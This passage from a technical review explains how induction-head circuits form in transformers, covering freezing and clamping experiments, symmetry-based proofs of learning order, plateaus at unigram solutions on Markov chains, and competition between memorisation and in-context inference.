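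The induction circuit needs three matrices. Bietti and colleagues train only these and the feed-forward matrix, and leave the embeddings and most of the value and output weights at their random starting values. The frozen matrices still have a use, since they move copied information into new directions where it does not interfere with the original. The three trained matrices have to store the following associations:

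| Part of the circuit | Matrix | Required associations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | $W_O^2$ | The attended token with the same token in the output |
| Matching | $W_K^2$ | The current token with the same token as retrieved by the first layer |
| Previous-token head | $W_K^1$ | Each position with the position before it |

### Learning from the output downwards

Bietti and colleagues then froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps. The two key matrices learned nothing while the copying matrix was frozen, but the copying matrix learned the right associations even while attention was still random and almost uniform.

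The model can learn to copy retrieved characters to the output before it learns where to attend, because when a trigger character reappears, its output character must already be in the context, while other characters may not be. An average over the whole context therefore contains slightly more of the correct character than usual. The predictions remain poor, but the gradient can still link each retrieved character to itself in the output. Once these links exist, attending to the right position raises the probability of the correct character, so the key matrices receive a useful gradient.

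The second-layer key matrix learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first-layer key matrix did with the second layer frozen. Learning both together worked better still, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that feedback between them may be the reason. When all the matrices were trained from the start, the model learned global bigrams first and copying improved early, but in-context predictions improved only slightly until the slower key matrices caught up.

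The data affected the stages differently. Fewer or rarer triggers slowed learning, apparently because the model had fewer examples from which to learn copying. Variable triggers instead seemed to slow the learning of the key matrices, since the model then had to learn to match many more characters.

Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps are enough to build the circuit, one on $W_O^2$, then one on $W_K^2$, then one on $W_K^1$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, nearly orthogonal random embeddings and a simplified version of the task. It also assumes this order, so only the freezing experiments show that training tends to follow it. Those experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum on the reduced model, and Bietti and colleagues report similar observations after restoring components such as trained embeddings and non-linear feed-forward layers.

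The theorem also predicts a weakness. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, point out that after the three steps, the strength of the association between positions $t$ and $t-1$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\left(1-\frac1t\right) P(\text{the first trigger is at position } t-1).$$

Even if the first trigger were equally likely at positions 10 and 100, the association would be nine times weaker at position 100. Consistent with this, Bietti and colleagues observed that their models learned to attend one step back much faster at early positions than at late ones. Wang and Sato prove that an encoding based on the distance between tokens removes the problem, because all positions then train the same association. Their version, however, links "one step back" to each token seen in training, so the circuit does not activate for unfamiliar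 tokens.

### A proof of the order without a schedule

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the order in which the parts of the circuit are learned without training one matrix at a time. Each input has $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model has to return its label. Items, labels and position codes are random vectors that change with every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. A fixed matrix $M$ links the position codes of an item and its label, and the first layer can learn to use this link.

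The model is a two-layer disentangled transformer with one head per layer and a linear output layer. For vectors of dimension $D$, it has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues prove that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, whatever the size of the model. Three of these dimensions belong to the first layer, twelve to the second and four to the output layer.

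The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all item and label vectors in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. The only square matrices that stay the same under every such rotation are multiples of the identity. Blocks that compare positions can also contain multiples of $M$, and blocks that mix tokens with positions must be zero. If the weights have this form at one step, the gradient has it too, and so do the weights at the next step. The argument requires weights that start at exactly zero and gradients averaged over the whole data distribution. The weights still ended up close to the predicted form when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

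Only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the final item attend to positions where the first layer has retrieved the same item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, passes on the label that the second layer has attended to.

Together these numbers form an induction circuit, and they correspond to $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ in the work of Bietti and colleagues. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit formed in almost the same way but slightly sooner.

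Their second theorem covers this three-number model. It assumes gradient flow from zero, vectors that are exactly orthogonal and of length 1, and a final item that always comes from the last pair. A parameter counts as having emerged once it reaches 1/2. The order is then always $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, with times

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

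where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors".

An approximation for long contexts makes the reason visible. Early in training, the amount of the correct label in the model's output is about

$$\frac{\gamma}{2N}\left(1 + \frac{\beta\, e^{\alpha}}{2N}\right).$$

The factor $1/2N$ in front of the brackets is the attention the correct label gets when the second layer spreads its attention evenly. The $1/2N$ inside the brackets comes from the first layer, which at first retrieves only a small fraction of each label's item.

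At the start, only the copying parameter $\gamma$ has a nonzero gradient, of order $1/N$. The gradient for the matching parameter $\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma/N^2$, so matching can be learned only after copying has begun, and from a much weaker signal. The gradient for the previous-token head's parameter $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta\gamma/N^2$, so $\alpha$ starts to grow only after both of the others. From then on, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reinforce each other, because improving either the previous-token head or matching makes the other more useful.

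For $N = 100$, this approximation puts the three emergence times at about 70, 10,000 and 17,000 units. The loss falls by only half a percent while copying is learned, because the output is still an average of some 200 vectors. The circuit doesn't yet work when all three parameters have reached 1/2, since at $\alpha = 1/2$ the last label gives its own item less than 1% of its attention. In the same approximation, the runaway growth that finally lowers the loss comes at about $2.5N^2$, or 25,000 units. The threshold of 1/2 is therefore rather early as a marker, but the time to form the circuit still grows quadratically with $N$, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long.

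The delay in this model depends on how strongly a long context dilutes the signal, whereas in the three-factor model it depends on the size of the starting weights. All the weights here start at zero, but the three-factor model would never learn if all its factors started at exactly zero. Both effects could delay learning in a real transformer.

Muşat and colleagues measured emergence times that agreed with the quadratic law, but they tracked $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which exist only in the simplified architecture. They also trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices and learned embeddings, on a version of the task with 32 tokens. The trained transformer's weights had the same structure, with one dominant pattern for each of the three parts. This supports the description of the finished circuit, but it is weaker evidence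 for the timing, which could change with Adam or random starting weights.

Nichani and colleagues trained the first layer before the second, which does not contradict this order. In the notation used here, their training started with $\gamma$ already at 1 and $\beta$ small but positive.

### Competing circuits on an invariant subspace

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the symmetry argument to any task in which the next token depends on a list of short blocks of tokens. Such tasks include looking up pairs, matching longer histories (as in higher-order Markov chains), and following a chain of several lookups.

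The data may also contain fixed associations between common tokens, which a model can memorise, alongside rare tokens whose vectors change between sequences. Swapping one pair of associated tokens for another must leave the distribution unchanged, and each block starts at a random position. The theorem also assumes that the model has orthogonal embeddings of length 1, a single matrix in place of separate queries and keys, and fixed value and output projections that write to separate parts of the residual stream.

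Under these conditions, gradient descent on the average loss again keeps the weights in a small subspace once they are inside it. Every direction in this subspace has a simple meaning, such as "attend to the previous position" or "output the token that head 1 retrieved". Musat and colleagues do not prove that weights outside the subspace move towards it, but in their experiments the weights became more aligned with it during training. They sketch extensions to learned value matrices and discuss feed-forward layers and normalisation, but their main experiments use attention-only transformers.

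For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the subspace has 28 dimensions, four of which grow large. Three of these are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The fourth, $\delta$, lets the model predict a token's usual partner directly from the token itself, which is in-weights learning. Because $\delta$ is useful without any other part of the circuit, it grows first, like the global bigrams described by Bietti and colleagues.

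Once $\delta$ is large, it removes most of the reason to learn induction. Suppose a share $f_r$ of tokens is rare and a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner with probability $f_v$. The gradient for the induction circuit then shrinks to approximately

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

times what it would have been without memorisation. If both shares are 10%, this is 0.19. The other 81% of examples already have a loss near zero and no longer contribute. Repeating the relevant pair in the context works in the opposite direction and strengthens the gradient. The formula becomes exact only for a very large vocabulary and a fully learned $\delta$.

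Induction circuits can also compete with one another. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can form three different ones, with the previous-token head and the induction head in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial values of two weights and recorded which circuit the model learned. One weight set how strongly layer 2 matched against the output of layer 1, and the other set how strongly layer 3 matched against the output of layer 2.

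A strong initial link between layers 2 and 3 tended to favour the circuit in those layers, as one would expect. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong initial link between layers 1 and 2, which it does not use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both links to be strong initially, although it uses only one of them.

Musat and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on which parts the circuits share. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so progress on one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both. It needs layer 2 to attend one step back, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that layer to look for matches. It also needs layer 3 to match against a different head than the circuit in layers 1 and 3 does. A strong link between layers 2 and 3 could therefore hold back the circuit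 in layers 1 and 3 and let the one in layers 1 and 2 win. The boundaries between winners fit this explanation, since they were sharp wherever the circuit in layers 2 and 3 was involved and blurred between the other two. Training curves from 12 random starts also appeared to support it, but there is no proof, and the map covers only two of the starting weights. The map does show that the strongest initial link does not always predict which circuit wins.

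### A Bayesian theory of the previous-token head

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study how much data each part needs rather than when it forms during training. They use "copy head" to mean the previous-token head, not the second layer's copying weights.

In their task, a single attention layer has to output the previous token at every position. Tokens are independent and uniformly random, there is no causal mask, and the first position has to output the last token. Because training gives the correct answer at each position, the head is useful without a second layer, which it would need in a real induction circuit.

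The theory starts from a Gaussian prior over the model's weights, which favours small weights, and gives the most probable attention pattern after $P$ training sequences. Two numbers describe the pattern, one for uniform attention to the whole sequence and one for attention to the previous token. With softmax attention, these numbers depend on each other because the attention weights in each row sum to 1.

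Uniform attention costs nothing under the prior, since it needs no differences between scores. To pick out one token among $L$, the head needs a score advantage of about $\ln L$, and the penalty for this grows as $\ln^2 L$. The benefit from fitting the data grows with $P/L$. The two balance when $P$ is of order

$$L \ln^2 L .$$

The most probable pattern changes from uniform attention to previous-token attention when the amount of training data passes a threshold. Near the threshold, the two patterns are separate minima of the same function, so the best solution jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. In the main example, the jump came at about 300 training sequences, and the loss dropped abruptly.

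Linear attention, which omits the softmax, behaves differently. At first the best solution ignores the context. According to the theory, uniform attention appears at about 23 sequences and grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. From about 320 sequences onwards, previous-token attention takes over in a smooth crossover without a second phase transition.

Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions on attention layers trained either with Adam or with a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian posterior. The measured patterns and thresholds agreed closely with the theory across different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. For linear attention, they reported only the Adam runs that reached the best minimum, whereas all runs with softmax attention reached it. The agreement is impressive for a theory that assumes very wide models and strong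 regularisation. However, they tested only single-layer networks like the one in the theory, and they leave open whether adding the second layer would change the type of transition.

They also conclude that the onset of the previous-token head in softmax models is intrinsically unpredictable, because a first-order transition happens without warning. This holds for their comparison of finished models trained on different amounts of data, but not necessarily for a single training run. In the three-factor model and in the theory of Muşat and colleagues, the weights that form the circuit grow throughout the plateau, so someone who measured them directly could anticipate the change while the loss was still almost flat.

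## Stages of learning on Markov chains

A transformer already predicts better than chance while its induction circuit is still forming. Edelman and colleagues identified these early predictions for Markov data by comparing a model with simple rules throughout training. The model stays at the unigram solution for a long time, then changes quickly to the bigram solution. Later work explains why the loss is so flat before this change, and what happens when there are few enough training chains to memorise.

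### From uniform to unigram to bigram

The main experiments used chains with two or three states, sequences of 100 tokens, and a two-layer attention-only transformer with a 16-dimensional residual stream. Every sequence came from a new random transition matrix. Edelman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of three rules: equal probabilities for all tokens, the unigram solution and the bigram solution. They measured the difference using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.

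The untrained model gave all tokens about the same probability. Its loss soon fell to the level of the unigram solution and stayed near it for a long time, then fell rapidly again, close to the Bayes optimum. During the plateau, the model's predictions were much closer to the unigram solution than to the bigram solution. Around the second fall, they became closer to the bigram solution. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the second fall came at different times. One-layer models never improved noticeably on the unigram solution, even with eight times as much training.

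For two states and very long sequences, predicting both states with equal probability gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unigram solution 0.56 and the bigram solution 0.48. The model therefore gets about 60% of the possible improvement before it has an induction head. With more states, the unigram solution helps less because the stationary distribution of a random chain is closer to uniform.

Training on chains of order 2 adds a stage. A transformer with three heads per layer went from uniform predictions to unigram, bigram and finally trigram predictions, with a plateau before each new rule.

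### A minimal model and two gradient steps

To see how the layers interact, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model without softmax. The score for token $i$ at position $p$ is

$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{t \le p} \mathbf{1}(x_t = i) \sum_{d=0}^{t-1} v_d\, W(x_p, x_{t-d}) .$$

The number $v_d$ is the first layer's weight on the token $d$ places back. The second layer matches tokens using the table $W$, which has an entry for each pair of tokens. If $v_1 = 1$, all other $v_d$ are zero, and $W$ is the identity matrix, the score counts how often $i$ has followed the current token, which is the bigram solution. If only $v_0$ is nonzero and all entries of $W$ are equal, the score counts how often $i$ has occurred.

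They calculated the first two gradient steps for two states, starting with all weights equal. They used a margin loss, which penalises any wrong token whose score is not well below the correct one's. In the first step, the diagonal entries of $W$ grow about four times as much as the others, so the second layer starts to favour matches. The first layer learns almost nothing useful in this step. Each $v_d$ grows roughly in proportion to $(T-d)(T-d+1)/2$, where $T$ is the sequence length. For 100 tokens, this formula gives 5,050 for the current token and 4,950 for the previous one. $v_1$ overtakes the rest only in the second step, when $W$ already favours matches.

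The second step also raises $v_3$, $v_5$ and the values for the other odd distances, although the finished circuit doesn't use them. Odd distances had an advantage for the same reason in the two-state example for the theorem of Nichani and colleagues. Full transformers showed the same odd-even pattern in their first layer shortly before the second fall in the loss, which is good evidence that the minimal model captures part of how they learn.

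The calculation also suggests how a model reaches the unigram solution. If $W$ changes slowly, its entries stay nearly equal while $v_0$ outgrows the other entries of $v$, which produces the unigram weights. But when Edelman and colleagues trained the minimal model, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so this mechanism doesn't explain why the plateau in a full transformer is so long. They also prove that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution, but only if the second step uses a special set of chains that provide no unigram information.

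### Evidence that the unigram solution causes the delay

Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram solution delays learning of the bigram solution, and tested this by changing the distribution of the Markov chains used in training. At one extreme, the two rows of the transition matrix were almost equal, so the current token helped little in predicting the next and the unigram solution was nearly optimal. At the other extreme, the rows were near mirror images, so if A followed A 80% of the time, B followed B about 80% of the time. Both tokens were then about equally common, and the unigram solution was hardly better than guessing. The researchers evaluated every model on the original distribution. The less useful the unigram solution was in training, the sooner the models learned the bigram solution, and without a unigram signal there was no long plateau.

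This comparison changes two things at once. On exactly mirrored chains, the bigram solution lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. On the original chains, a model at the unigram solution can only go from 0.56 to 0.48. Learning induction therefore reduces the loss more than twice as much on mirrored chains, so we should expect faster learning there even if the unigram solution doesn't slow it. The gradient calculation has the same ambiguity. For mirrored chains, the first step no longer favours the current token, but it also strengthens only the diagonal of $W$.

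The faster training gives the original interpretation some support. Unigram predictions and induction circuits both require the model to copy tokens from the context to the output, so removing an early reason to learn copying could have slowed training. The experiment shows that a model can learn induction without a unigram stage. To show that this stage causes the delay, an experiment would have to vary the value of the unigram solution while keeping the further gain from the bigram solution constant. The abstract is suitably cautious, claiming only that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one.

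### Why the loss is nearly flat at simpler solutions

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves that the simpler solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is almost zero. The result holds for chains of any order and any number of tokens.

Suppose each token depends on the two before it, and the current token is A. B comes next with probability 0.8 after AA and 0.4 after BA, and the two pairs are equally common. The best prediction from the current token alone is 0.6, which is 0.2 too low after AA and 0.2 too high after BA. A small change to the weights that raises both predictions by the same amount helps after AA and hurts equally after BA. To lower the loss, a change has to affect the two cases differently, so the model has to use the older token.

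The general argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \big(\hat p(s) - p(s)\big)\,\nabla \log \hat p(s)\right],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction and $p$ the true distribution of the next token. Suppose that $\nabla \log \hat p$ depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, and that $\hat p$ is the correct probability given those tokens. For each set of recent tokens, the errors then average to zero over everything that came before, and so does the gradient.

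Varre and colleagues show that a two-layer disentangled transformer can meet both conditions approximately. It can predict order-$n$ data from fewer tokens if some first-layer heads retrieve those tokens, the other heads output zero, and the second layer ignores these unused heads. An unused head then affects the prediction only if it starts producing output and the second layer starts using it, which is the same obstacle as in the product model of plateaus. The second layer also can't easily start attending to other positions, because the derivative of a softmax weight is proportional to the weight itself, and positions that don't match have weights close to zero.

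At the solution that uses the last $k-1$ tokens, the theorem bounds the size of the gradient by terms of the order

$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat p_k - p_k\|^2 \;+\; T\sqrt c\, e^{-c} .$$

Here $c$ sets the size of the attention weights, $\hat p_k$ is the estimate from counting in a context of length $T$, and $p_k$ is the true probability given those $k-1$ tokens. The second term is already tiny for moderate weights, about $10^{-5}$ for $T = 1{,}000$ and $c = 20$. The first term is the squared error of the counting estimate. Varre and colleagues state that it falls exponentially with $T$, which seems too fast, since the squared error of an estimated frequency normally falls like $1/T$. But the conclusion still holds at the slower rate as long as $c$ grows more slowly than $T^2$.

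A model that comes close to one of these points will therefore improve very slowly, which explains the plateaus at the loss of each simpler rule. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches these points, in what order, or how long it stays near them. Under some further assumptions, rules that skip positions, such as matching only the token two places back, are near-stationary too, so small gradients alone cannot explain why trained models usually learn the rules in the familiar order. The gradient is also small near a local minimum, like the ones that trap one-layer models on a single fixed chain, so only the experiments show that two-layer models escape.

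In one such experiment, a model with two first-layer heads learned order-2 Markov chains over a vocabulary of five tokens. At the start, both heads attended equally to all positions. At the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, and afterwards one moved to the token two places back. The spare head thus duplicated the useful one at the plateau instead of switching off, which resembles the competitive phase that Yüksel and colleagues saw in one-layer models. The theory allows for such duplicates, but the theorem assumes infinitely long sequences, and these had only 32 tokens.

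### Four algorithms for a finite set of chains

Memorising transition matrices doesn't help when every sequence has a new one. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead fixed a set of 4 to 2,048 matrices before training and drew every sequence from one of them. Each chain had ten states, and each sequence had 512 tokens. The sequences were always new, but a two-layer transformer could store the matrices and use the context only to recognise which one applied.

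They call this retrieval, in contrast to inference, which estimates the next token from the context alone. Retrieval weights each stored matrix $P_n$ by how well it explains the context:

$$P(\text{next token is } j) \propto \sum_n L_n\, P_n(j \mid x_t) .$$

The factor $L_n$ multiplies either the stationary probabilities of the observed tokens (unigram retrieval) or the probabilities of the observed transitions (bigram retrieval). To see how the algorithms differ, take two stored two-state chains that repeat the current token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

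| Algorithm | Probability of A after A A A | Probability of a repeat after a long sequence from a new chain that repeats 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Unigram inference | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Bigram retrieval is quickest on familiar chains because it only has to identify the chain. Choosing among 128 matrices takes seven bits of information, whereas estimating a ten-state matrix involves 90 free probabilities. On an unfamiliar chain, retrieval stays wrong no matter how long the context is. Bigram inference, which a statistical induction head performs, works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar chains.

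Park and colleagues used two tests to determine which algorithm a model resembled. The first was to shuffle the context, which destroys information about transitions but not about frequencies, so it should harm only bigram algorithms. The second was to check whether the model's predictions on an unfamiliar chain were closer to the training matrices than to a fresh random set, as they should be if the model is retrieving. With few chains, the models ended up with retrieval, and with many chains they changed from unigram to bigram inference. Among models trained for 839 steps, the error on unfamiliar chains dropped abruptly once the training set had more than 64 chains.

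Near that number, the outcome also depended on how long training lasted. With 128 chains, an induction head appeared at about 600 steps and improved predictions on both training chains and unfamiliar ones. Later the error rose again on unfamiliar chains but not on training chains, because the model was slowly moving to bigram retrieval, which has a lower training loss.

Park and colleagues also fitted each model's predictions almost perfectly as a weighted average of the four algorithms. More tellingly, weights fitted only on training chains predicted how the error on unfamiliar chains would rise and fall. But these results describe only the models' outputs, so they don't prove that a model contains four separate mechanisms.

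The number of chains needed for bigram inference depended on both the model and the data. Making the embeddings four times wider raised it sixteenfold, to 1,024, presumably because a larger model memorises transition matrices faster. With only two states, bigram inference hardly appeared even with 2,048 chains, because there is so little to memorise per chain.

### Separate circuits and the competition between them

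Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a sparse circuit for each of the four algorithms. They went through the network's connections one at a time, replacing the vector passed along each with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

Unigram inference needs only uniform attention in the first layer, which averages over the context, followed by a feed-forward layer. Unigram retrieval starts from the same average, then uses the current token and both feed-forward layers to look up a stored matrix. Bigram inference uses an induction circuit, though much of the matching information also passes through the first feed-forward layer.

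Bigram retrieval also uses a previous-token head, but it does no matching. The first feed-forward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring tokens as one vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context, and the second feed-forward layer combines the average with the current token to make the prediction. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because if each pair's vector were just the sum of separate codes for its two tokens, the average would preserve only the frequencies of individual tokens. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's average with another's, the model predicted according to the other chain's transition matrix. A strong previous-token head therefore doesn't by itself indicate induction, and only the second layer's attention distinguishes the two bigram circuits.

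The traced circuits also made it possible to test why the number of chains matters. An induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, so the outcome may depend on whether memorisation gets ahead first. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore larger gradients, while the other's gradients shrink. In these experiments, the boundary between the two outcomes was at about 94 chains, where runs that differed only in random seed either formed an induction head early or never formed one.

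Slowing the growth of the previous-token head, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for induction. Giving the network the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number tenfold. A race between circuits would produce both results, which are hard to explain if the number of chains simply determines which solution is better.

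Above this boundary, the network may learn induction first and later switch to memorisation. The time until memorisation took over grew rapidly with the number of chains, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. They suggest that the network cannot reliably store more transition matrices than this. The figure is specific to their small model, and no finite experiment can show that memorisation would never take over.

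### The induction transition with two parameters

For an unlimited number of chains, Gibson and colleagues used the symmetry between tokens to reduce an attention-only transformer to eight numbers plus its weights for distances. The reduced model's loss had the same long unigram plateau and sudden fall as a full transformer's. Apart from the weights that mix the model's outputs, only two numbers mattered: $\delta$, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and $\beta$, how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the first layer has retrieved the current token.

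Both are zero at the unigram solution. If every small correlation is ignored, they first affect the loss through their product $\beta\delta$, so the solution is a saddle point. It would then be unclear why training makes both numbers positive, since making both negative gives the same product. A more careful calculation finds two weak slopes:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N} .$$

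$N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ is close to $\log N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn.

The slope for $\delta$ exists because a random chain returns to the same state after two steps slightly more often than chance: with ten states, the probability is 0.108 on average instead of 0.100. The token before the current one therefore weakly predicts the next, and the first layer can pass it directly to the output. This makes a previous-token head slightly useful on its own even before the second layer can match, although the finished circuit doesn't use this route.

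The slope for $\beta$ comes from the first layer's uniform average. Just after an earlier occurrence of the current token, that average contains slightly more of the current token than usual. The excess is only about $1/i$ at position $i$, but summing it over the sequence gives the logarithm.

Once both numbers are of order 1, the softmax makes further growth far more effective, and the loss falls steeply. The length of the plateau is proportional to $N/\log N$, or to $2N/(\log N)^2$ when the model predicts every token. Doubling the sequence length from 512 to 1,024 should make the plateau about 1.8 times as long in the first case and 1.6 times as long in the second. This is consistent with the theorem of Varre and colleagues, since both slopes approach zero as sequence length goes to infinity.

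The scaling held in the reduced model and in a more standard transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent. In another test, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last token, which removes the direct slope for $\delta$. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, and $\delta$ now grew with the square of time. They caution that other optimisers and position encodings add effects the theory leaves out.

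Muşat and colleagues found that the delay grew as $N^2$ in their task. One likely reason for the difference is that the relevant pair occurs only once in each of their contexts. In a Markov chain, the current token recurs throughout the sequence, and each recurrence adds to the gradient.

### What the finished circuit computes

A trained induction head does not simply count exact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that with finite attention weights the circuit mixes the predictions of different orders. For a chain of order 1, if $K$ of $T$ positions match and a match has an attention score $\beta$ higher than a mismatch, the output is

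$$\frac{(e^\beta - 1)\,K\,\hat p_{\text{bigram}} + T\,\hat p_{\text{unigram}}}{(e^\beta - 1)\,K + T} .$$

For the sequence A B A C A B A and a match score of $\beta = 2$, the output is a mixture of 73% bigram solution and 27% unigram solution. Once the model has a previous-token head, increasing $\beta$ therefore moves it gradually from the unigram solution to the bigram solution.

Classical language models used similar mixtures, called Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, to handle rare contexts, but with fixed proportions, whereas the transformer's proportions depend on the context. If the current token has never occurred before, $K$ is zero and the circuit reduces to the unigram solution without a separate rule. For longer histories, the transformer's mixture also includes matches that skip a position, which the classical method doesn't use.

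A special token at the beginning of the sequence can also correct the counts by adding the same amount to each. This happens if the second layer always gives the token a fixed score and the token's value is spread evenly over the vocabulary. With three possible tokens, giving the special token as much attention as three matches adds one to each count, which is Bayes-optimal for uniformly random transition matrices.

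Experiments on second-order chains with five tokens indicate that trained models use both corrections. When each pair of tokens had its own independent next-token probabilities, models with a beginning token attended to that token and to exact matches. Models without a beginning token attended to exact matches and gave some attention to partial matches. Both versions came close to the Bayes optimum, while strict counting did badly on short sequences.

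In other data, pairs with the same latest token had similar next-token probabilities, so partial matches were informative. On this data, the models used partial matches even when a beginning token was available, and gave more weight to a match on the latest token than to one on the older token. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers, one for each kind of partial match, predicted as well as fully trained transformers, including standard ones with feed-forward layers. The optimal values of these numbers are still unknown, so the theory explains what kind of estimate the circuit makes but not exactly how much smoothing training should produce.

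## Experiments that hold parts of the circuit fixed during training

Clamping means fixing chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training, so that the model only has to learn the rest of the circuit. If learning then speeds up, the clamped part was contributing to the delay. Singh and colleagues developed this method for induction circuits and used it to study the first layer, matching and copying separately. They found that copying was a separate bottleneck that grew with the number of labels the model had to copy, though this doesn't mean copying is the hardest part of every induction circuit.

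### The task and the sudden improvement

Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the images. The model has to give the repeated image's label. After A 0 B 1 A, for example, the answer is 0. There are 50 characters (the classes), with one image of each, and a fixed image-recognition network turns the images into vectors. Every sequence pairs its images with random labels from a set of five, so memorising which label belongs to which image doesn't help. There are 78,400 different training sequences.

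The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no feed-forward layers. Singh and colleagues trained it with Adam and computed the loss only on the final prediction.

Guessing among all five labels gives an accuracy of 20% and a loss of 1.61 nats. The model soon learned to divide its prediction equally between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% and 0.69 nats, and then stopped improving for a while. Like those of a model at the unigram solution on Markov chains, its predictions didn't depend on which token followed which. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. At the same time, the second-layer heads began to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. The trained model also did well on 100 new classes and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it hadn't just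 memorised the training sequences.

### Tracking a part and supplying it

The usual way to study such a transition is with progress measures, which are quantities that researchers compute at intervals during ordinary training. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used four of them on a similar task, with eight pairs of items and labels in each context and 32 possible labels:

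- the attention from each token to the one before it, in the first layer
- the attention from the query to its correct label, in the second layer
- the total attention from the query to all labels in the context
- the probability that the model predicts one of the labels in the context

The last two rose during a slow early phase, when the model could improve its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 by guessing among the labels in the context. The first two rose at the sudden transition that followed.

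Singh and colleagues object that such curves only show which changes happen together. The three-factor product model shows why this matters. Suppose we track $a$ by setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 at each checkpoint and computing the loss. This loss is still 0.48 halfway through the plateau and 0.32 at time 95, just before it collapses. It stays high because $a$ grows slowly while $b$ and $c$ are small, not because $a$ is hard to learn. If we instead hold $b$ and $c$ at 1 from the start of training, the loss falls smoothly to 0.07 within one unit of time.

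The transformer behaved the same way. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one perfect second-layer attention, copying appeared to emerge suddenly. But when they supplied that attention from the first step of training, copying improved smoothly.

The objection applies to the progress measures but not to Reddy's interventions. He built a smaller model with three numbers controlling its attention and fixed one of them, a general preference for labels over items, at zero. The transition still occurred, so it doesn't depend on this preference. He then removed the slow phase by using only eight labels and including all of them in every context. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, which suggests that learning to output labels from the context helps the rest of the circuit form.

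Clamping requires a researcher to know the circuit already in order to supply its ideal activations, and each training step takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a progress measure. Singh and colleagues also tried copying a finished first layer from another model, and learning was much faster when that model had the same initial weights. Models with different initial weights can store the previous token in different directions of the residual stream, and a new second layer then has to find the right ones. Singh and colleagues therefore fixed activations instead of weights.

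### Five computations and six training runs

Singh and colleagues divide the work of an induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The same head copies that token into the current position's residual stream.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right directions of the residual stream. They call this routing.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the same item in the keys.
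5. The second-layer head copies the attended value to the output.

Matching consists of steps 1, 2 and 4 together with the routing of queries and keys. Copying consists of step 5 and the routing of values. To study the smallest circuit that still showed a phase change, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest of the eight second-layer heads. They then compared runs in which the model had to learn different steps:

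| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar to the full run |
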